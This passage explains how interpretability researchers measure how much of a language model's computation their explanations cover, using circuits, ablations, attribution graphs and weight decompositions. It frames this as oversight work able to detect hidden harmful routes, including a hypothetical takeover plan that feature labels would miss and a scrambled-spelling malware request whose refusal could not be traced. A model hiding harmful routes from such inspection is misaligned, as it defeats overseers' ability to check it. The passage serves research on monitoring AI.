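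Nanda's other objection would apply even if Cammarata were right about every neuron. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could together be part of a plan to take over the world, and neither label would reveal it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% contradict each other less than they seem to, because a neuron can have a recognisable main function while most of what it contributes to the model's computation remains unexplained.

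Legible neurons would not rule out superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. A model might also spread a concept over the weak activations of many neurons, each of which has a clear main function. Cammarata's percentages depend most on weak activations.

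If neurons turn out to be good units, measurement becomes simpler in one respect. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so a library of neurons has no reconstruction error for that MLP. How much the library explains would then depend on the quality of its labels. But such a library leaves out the attention heads, and explanations based on it could be long, since most models aren't trained to use only a few neurons at a time. The essay gives good reason to test neurons alongside SAE features, but it doesn't yet contain a coverage figure for either.

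### From two scores to one

Researchers can measure both losses at once by using each feature's label to predict how active the feature should be. They decode these predictions into an activation, insert it into the model and measure the model's loss. A label that is too broad adds false activations that damage the output, and one that is too narrow leaves out real ones.

Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small. Their explanations were short patterns of tokens with gaps, which a program can apply without a language model. The explanations accounted for more of the model than a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens, a modest result for a small model. Paulo and Belrose report that their own earlier attempt, which predicted activations from written explanations, had mostly negative results. False positives may explain this. If an SAE has 131,000 features, of which 32 are active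 on a token, and each label wrongly predicts activity on only 0.1% of tokens, there will be an average of about 131 false activations per token alongside the 32 real ones.

Where nobody has run such a test, a rough estimate has to do. Suppose an SAE reproduces 80% of the model's behaviour, 50% of the features active on a typical token have labels, and 70% of those labels are right. (These numbers are invented.) The best guess for the share that the library explains is

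$$0.80\times0.50\times0.70=0.28$$

or 28%, although each number alone might look respectable in a report.

The multiplication assumes that the three shares are independent. Features with correct labels have to matter as much to the behaviour as the others, and the SAE's failures have to be spread evenly over both. Correct labels cover 35% of the active features (half of 70%). If the failures are spread unevenly, the result could be anywhere between 15% and 35%. It is 15% if the 20% of behaviour that the SAE fails to reproduce all belongs to the correctly labelled features, and 35% if none of it does. If some features matter more than others, even this range doesn't hold, because a few unlabelled features could be responsible for most of what the model does.

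The 28% is also an average over single features, and a prediction usually depends on several. If five features produce an answer and a reader needs the right label for each, the chance of having all five right is $0.35^5$, or about 0.5%. That figure doesn't account for what the SAE failed to reproduce.

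## Testing a circuit that explains one behaviour

When several components interact to produce an answer, researchers usually explain the interaction with a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention an alternative from the 1990s, when studies modelled a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, as a machine switching between a fixed number of states. Researchers test a circuit by intervening on the model's activations, so the result concerns what the model uses and not only what a probe can read.

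### From a prompt template to a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the circuit GPT-2 small uses to predict the final "Mary" in the sentence where John gives a drink to Mary. This task is called indirect object identification.

The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of the correct name, such as "Mary", minus the score of the other name, such as "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one.

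To switch components off, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over other inputs. These inputs followed the same templates but contained three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the average contains no information about which name the model should choose. It still contains whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

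The researchers looked for the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced what one head passes directly to the output with its value from the three-name version. They repeated this for every head. The replacement made a large difference for a few heads in the last layers, the ones that copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers then searched in the same way for the heads that direct the attention of these copying heads, and continued back towards the input.

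The finished circuit has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% of the total, counting each head separately at every token position. As whole heads, the 26 make up 18% of the model's 144. The researchers also left all the MLPs running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit relies on parts that it doesn't explain.

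### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ the average when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For the indirect-object circuit, $F(M)$ was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance.

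A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate sets of components that can each do the whole task. Either set alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only one gives a wrong prediction of what happens when that set fails. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

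A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when we remove the same components from both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, the researchers could try only some of them. The difference was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads with the same function. But a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit therefore still lacks something important.

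A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Removing components one at a time is not enough to test this, because a component with a backup looks useless as long as the backup is there. For each component $v$, the researchers therefore looked for a set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

should then be large. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low bar. Other circuits do worse. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examines six circuits from earlier research, and in two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

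A simpler version of the indirect-object circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could, with enough effort, have found these examples without the circuit.

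### How the score depends on the ablation

Dividing $F(C)$ by $F(M)$, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a circuit credit for whatever the model can do with all its components ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtract this baseline:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ stands for the model with everything ablated.

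In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit has 3.05, and the baseline, with every component ablated, has 0.5. Faithfulness is then (3.05 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 85%. Suppose a different method of ablating the same components lowers the circuit's logit difference to 1.4 and the baseline's to −0.1. Faithfulness falls to (1.4 + 0.1)/(3.5 + 0.1), or 42%, although the full model and the circuit's components are the same. The replacement values flow into the components that the circuit keeps, so they change the circuit's output as well as the baseline's.

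*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that real circuits are just as sensitive. It compared seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same procedure. Researchers can replace a component's output for all later components (node ablation) or for only one of them (edge ablation). They can insert zeros, noise, an average, or the activation from another input (resample ablation). They can ablate at every token position or only at positions outside the circuit.

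For the indirect-object circuit, edge ablation gave much higher scores than node ablation. Edge ablation at specific token positions best represents the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, and its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

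The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences, then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher result. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. An average of 87% therefore doesn't mean the circuit reproduces 87% of the behaviour on a typical prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

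The right ablation depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so that they know the true circuit. One model computes the share of characters so far that are x's, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the positions intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Earlier researchers had tested search algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, so the algorithms seemed to miss parts of the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues used edge-level resampling both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

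The same applies to sentences about Mary and John. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next should use zero ablation. Mean ablation is suitable if the circuit only has to explain the choice between the names.

### Testing what each component does

These scores test whether the circuit contains the right components, but not whether the components are described correctly. A circuit could be 87% faithful even if the description of every head in it were wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from 2022, tests the descriptions too. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple computations and states which part of the model carries out each one. The method then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies a swap should make no difference.

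Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. A should give the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so we can insert its activation from the second input into a run on the first. C's activation can come from any input. The method works back from the output, chooses a random permitted swap at every step, and repeats this for many inputs. If the model performs much worse with the swaps, the explanation has left out something the model uses.

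Wang and colleagues had applied similar reasoning to part of their circuit. They claimed that the heads that detect the repeated name pass on its position rather than the name itself. To test this, they replaced these heads' output with their output from sentences that had different names in the same positions, which had little effect on the logit difference. Using output from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference nearly as much as disrupting the next group of heads directly.

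Redwood Research uses resampling because a researcher who calls a component unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information. Later components may still depend on its output staying within the usual range, and replacing that output with zeros or an average can move it outside that range.

The test is more demanding when the explanation is more specific. If an explanation treats the whole model as one step that produces the right answer, no swap is informative and the explanation always passes. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent are interchangeable. The method also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the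 number of layers.

### Comparing search methods on a benchmark

Several algorithms can now search for circuits automatically, and some methods draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. To compare search algorithms, Mueller and colleagues tested them on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and calculated the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

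$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections. A score of 0 is best. The table gives the results for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation instead of rerunning the model each time.

| Search method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
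|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, values from another prompt | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Connections, average values | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Connections, values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Selecting individual connections worked much better than selecting whole components, partly because including a component means including all its outgoing connections. Searching with values from another prompt worked better than searching with averages, but Mueller and colleagues also scored the circuits with values from another prompt, which favours methods that search with them. The circuits for science questions were less faithful than those for indirect objects.

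A score near zero doesn't show that a small circuit is enough, because circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up less than 1% of the range being averaged. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour below that size and all of it at or above that size, the method would still score below 0.01.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, to check whether the methods found the right connections. The best method ranked true connections above others with an AUROC of 0.81, which is clearly better than chance but much less impressive than the scores near zero in the table.

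Another part of the benchmark, relevant to the dispute over neurons, tests whether researchers can change one intermediate result, such as the position of the correct answer, by editing selected units. Editing SAE features worked no better than editing neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition using the same benchmark, combining several circuit-search methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

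### Different circuits that pass the same tests

A search may find one faithful circuit when quite different ones would also have passed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent accounts of which logical operations its neurons performed, making more than 45,000 explanations in total.

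The researchers had the same problem when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps when the researchers intervened on them. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

The median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The number fell as a network had to learn more tasks at once, up to about four. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations, but nobody has shown this. The researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

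Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. In these experiments it still left more than one explanation, and having one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Someone who wants to predict or steer a behaviour can accept that it has several explanations, as long as the one they use works. An overseer who has to rule out every route to a harmful output can't stop at one sufficient circuit, because the model may have others. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that matter most after someone has disabled the usual route.

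### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit that matches the model on a sample of inputs may fail on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out within a limited region. For an image $x$ and a small radius ε, they require that

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_M(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

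where $f_C$ and $f_M$ are the outputs of the circuit and the model. There are infinitely many such images, so the researchers can't test them one at a time. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and verification software calculates bounds on the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with the full model and removes a component whenever the software can prove that the requirement still holds.

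On four image datasets, circuits found by an ordinary search met the requirement in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they averaged 19 filters (the image-processing units of these networks), compared with 16 for the ordinary circuits. But the certified search took about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary search took a quarter of a second.

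Under a separate guarantee, the circuit must match the model for every set of values that the ablated components could take on inputs in the region, so the result doesn't depend on whether they are replaced with zeros or averages. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement in 33% to 63% of cases.

Hadad and colleagues also show how a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Suppose three components output $b$, $a$ and $a$, each 0 or 1, and the circuit combines them with XOR. The two copies of $a$ cancel, so the result is $b$. Removing one copy changes the result, but removing both does not, so a test that removes one component at a time would keep both. The researchers prove that their search avoids such unnecessary components if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Their two guarantees together ensure this property under certain conditions.

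The experiments used small vision models, and verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The proofs also cover only inputs very close to the chosen images, so they make the result more certain but not much more general.

### What a faithful circuit adds to coverage

Even a circuit that passed all these tests would explain only the kind of input it was built for. Suppose that sentences like those about Mary and John make up one in 100,000 of the inputs in the distribution $D$. If we treat 85% faithfulness as reproducing the model's output on 85% of these sentences, the circuit adds at most

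$$0.85\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=0.00085\%$$

to coverage. With perfect faithfulness it would add 0.001%. Covering a tenth of all inputs would take about 11,800 such circuits with no overlap between them.

The true contribution is probably smaller, because the logit difference compares only two names, whereas coverage can compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half goes to other tokens. A circuit could reproduce the difference between the two names and still get the probabilities of those other tokens wrong.

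Counting templates may underestimate what researchers have learned, because a model may use the same components for many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives evidence of this by comparing the indirect-object task with one in which the model must name the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and used largely the same process. However, both tasks require picking one of several items in the prompt, so the overlap may be much smaller for tasks that are less alike.

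*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this result and a later one, in which the indirect-object circuit also worked on variants of the prompt but with additional connections. It concludes that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't. In its own experiments, some attention heads were reused across symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task. Both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may handle the form of the answer rather than the reasoning before it.

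A component can also have different functions in different circuits. Induction heads, for example, were first known to continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurs earlier in a text and "A" appears again, they help predict "B". Wang and colleagues found that in the indirect-object circuit such heads instead signal the position of the repeated name, so it would be wrong to describe them there by their original function.

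Circuits do not always carry over between models either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) estimate whether two models solve a task in the same way without first having to describe how. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison. For the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research, which found a different circuit in Pythia models than in GPT-2. That research also found that larger models need more components even when the underlying algorithm stays the same.

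When reuse occurs, it mainly reduces the work of explaining the next circuit. If 78% of the heads already have a tested description that still applies, researchers have to work out only the remaining 22%. Coverage increases only after researchers run the assembled circuit on inputs for the new task and find that its output stays close to the model's.

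## Scoring explanations of a whole model

Explaining a whole model one circuit at a time would take thousands of circuits, even if many of them share components. Some researchers therefore start with the whole model and either train a more readable substitute for a large part of it or split its weights into small pieces that add up to the original weights.

### A substitute for the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a readable substitute for the MLPs of two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder. Where an ordinary transcoder serves a single MLP, each feature of this one reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ is then

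$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ lists how active the features at layer $k$ are, and the learned matrix $W_{k\to\ell}$ turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs at once, while the attention heads run as before. Small errors in the early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the transcoder soon receives activations unlike any in its training data.

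Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones. The rate could be higher or lower on ordinary text, which contains many near-certain tokens but also many on which the original model is wrong and unsure.

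This 50% is a coverage figure for a library of 10 million features, with the selected tokens as the input distribution. An input counts as covered if the top token is the same. The figure is generous because the test used the model's own attention heads, which nobody had to explain, and the features' actual activations, so the result would have been the same even if every label had been wrong.

### Error nodes and the correction for each prompt

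The replacement model gives a different answer from the original model half the time, so it is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model when they study a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run.

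The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it would do so even with useless features, because the corrections supply whatever is missing. Matching outputs therefore don't show that the features explain anything, and the features should instead be judged by how much of the calculation depends on the corrections.

An attribution graph makes this visible. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

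$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of the connection. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Haiku. Given the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California instead. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

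### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. For both scores, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $q_t$ the node's influence on the output through all paths. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it, completeness is the average share of input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by influence:

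$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t q_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t q_t}$$

The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone.

Suppose a graph is a chain of three links that runs from a token through two features to the output. Every node after the token gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 51%, because some influence is lost to errors at every link.

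On one prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer and with the same total number of features, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement score. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Raising completeness to the power of path length gives $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, which are close to the two replacement scores.

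Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the steps the model takes. When the research model completed the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the ordinary transcoders found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does amplify the concept step by step, the merged version misrepresents how it works, even though it scores better.

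Scores with the same name can measure different things. In Anthropic's version, a feature counts as explained even if nobody has labelled it. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the versions on the website Neuronpedia count only features that someone has put into a group. Those scores are closer to measuring what a reader of the graph has understood. Anthropic's published diagrams, which show a handful of such groups, have no score because the researchers deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts.

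### What the graphs miss

Fixing the attention patterns hides part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that is active on the correct answer, after the letter "B". It doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that information arrives through attention. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs by the research group OpenMOSS that include readable attention units, so far for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

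Explanations can also fail on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. An overseer would particularly want explanations for such prompts, which are also the least like the transcoder's training data.

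The graphs describe the corrected replacement model, so whether they also describe the original model needs separate tests. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The researchers also disturbed the activations in both models and compared how later activations changed. One layer later, the changes were in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

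Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify, that the published examples are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This share doesn't measure coverage, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. It's also hard to tell why they didn't find a mechanism. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku hadn't planned ahead.

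Other groups have since built their own versions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that produces the graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence starts from error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, say that error nodes were often so common that researchers could not trace the important circuits. They also compare the graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding out how it adds in general requires comparing many graphs.

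The same report gives a reason not to rely on a single score. Training the transcoders further to match the model's output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but didn't improve the replacement score.

Neurons might avoid the problem of error nodes, since they reproduce an MLP's output exactly. Ameisen and colleagues tried graphs of neurons, ignoring weak activations to keep the graphs readable, but these did substantially worse than graphs of transcoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates influence differently and reports that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do. About 100 neurons were enough on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, though that is a narrow task. The different ways of calculating influence may partly explain the disagreement.

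### Splitting the weights

A transcoder imitates what the model's layers do, but it may do so in a different way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead works with the model's own weights, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition that was developed mainly at Goodfire.

They begin by writing every weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple components:

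$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each component reads one direction of the activations ($v_c$) and writes to one direction of the output ($u_c$). The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for concepts that share dimensions. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training pushes it towards zero.

A second network then estimates how important each component is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If the estimate is right, we should be able to weaken or remove the unimportant components without changing the model's output. To test this, the researchers run the model with altered weights

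$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top+m_\Delta\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

A component with an importance of 1 must stay unchanged. A component with an importance of 0 can be set to any strength from fully on to fully off, and so can the remainder. Training minimises the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models.

Removing all the unimportant components together would be too easy a test. Suppose one component raises the next token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the output a lot. The output therefore has to stay the same for every combination of strengths. There are too many combinations to try, so the researchers draw some at random and use an adversarial search to find others that change the output as much as possible. The search adjusts the strengths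 step by step in the direction that most increases the divergence.

Two further penalties keep the explanation simple. One limits the total importance per token, so that few components count as important at a time. The other grows with how often a component is important, which encourages splitting a component that performs two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that without some demand for simplicity, treating the entire model as a single component would count as a complete decomposition.

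The strict ablation test also seems to prevent a problem seen in SAEs and transcoders. When researchers enlarge a feature dictionary, many narrow features tend to replace general ones. In a weight decomposition, the test may switch on narrow copies that a token doesn't need, and together they would spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available components eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

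### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. Of the 38,912 components available for its 24 weight matrices, about 10,000 were important often enough to count as live. An average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

The decomposition leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors and back. The table has 768 parameters for each of 50,277 tokens, almost 39 million in total, which is more than half of the model. The decomposition covers the other 28 million.

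The table below shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of components, always without the remainder Δ. Compute recovered refers to the model's own training run. Loss recovered uses uniform guessing as its baseline, which gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability and has a loss of $\ln 50{,}277$, or 10.83.

| Components in use | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
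| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

With only the important components, the reconstruction recovers about 97% of the loss but about 12% of the compute:

$$\frac{10.83-2.94}{10.83-2.71}\approx 0.97$$

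As with the GPT-4 SAE, the two percentages are compatible because the loss falls steeply early in training and slowly later. For this model, 97% of the total improvement over uniform guessing came in the first 12% of training. The remaining 88% of training lowered the loss by 0.23, and using the reconstruction raises it by exactly that amount.

The original model gives the correct next token an average probability of 6.7% (geometric mean), compared with 5.3% for the reconstruction and 0.002% for uniform guessing. An overseer may care most about abilities that a model acquires late in training, and these scores can't show whether the reconstruction lost those abilities in particular or became slightly worse at everything.

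Each component classed as unimportant may be negligible for a given token, but together these components affect the loss. Randomly weakening them, to half strength on average, gives a loss of 2.84, and removing them entirely raises it to 2.94.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figures of 8% to 27% with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced only one layer. The comparison favours the new method, but they caution that it assumes training used compute about equally efficiently for both models. Errors also have less room to accumulate in a small four-layer model than they would in GPT-4 if all its layers were replaced.

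They made a more direct comparison by training transcoders on the same small model and using them to replace all four MLPs. For a given number of active units, the weight components raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting units. But they had trained the components to match the model's output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained both with the same objectives, the weight components no longer had a consistent advantage, although they still did better on tests they hadn't been trained for.

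The adversarial test gave the worst results. The researchers searched for the most damaging strengths of the unimportant components and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. Uniform guessing can diverge from the original by at most 10.83, so after 160 steps the model's predictions were much worse than guessing. It is therefore not literally true that one can ablate the unimportant components in any combination.

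How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose 10,000 components each change some output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, while removing the 5,000 that push upwards shifts it by 50. An adversary can find those 5,000, but no ordinary input would pick them out. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable. But they haven't settled how many steps a faithful decomposition should withstand, so it is hard to say whether theirs is robust enough.

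### Why coverage needs a length

The best reconstruction in the table, with a compute recovered of 82%, uses all the components. It is also the least informative, because the components add up to nearly the original weights, and a copy of the model covers everything but explains nothing. To take length into account, one can ask for the best coverage within a given length:

$$C(k)=\max_{|E|\le k}\text{coverage}(E)$$

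Here $|E|$ is the length of library $E$ in bits. The curve is the coverage counterpart of Rao's limit on error, and it reaches 100% at or before the length of the model itself. An overseer would like to know how high the curve is at lengths short enough for someone to read. A single published result gives one point on or below the curve.

Ameisen and colleagues show part of such a curve for the attribution graph of one prompt, in which the model had to give the acronym of an invented organisation. They removed the least influential nodes and counted everything removed as error.

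| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of the influence, while going from 137 to 236 nodes adds only four percentage points. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a rough account of one answer. However, the 55 nodes come from a library of millions of features, and the next prompt will need different ones. A short explanation of one answer can therefore still depend on a very large library.

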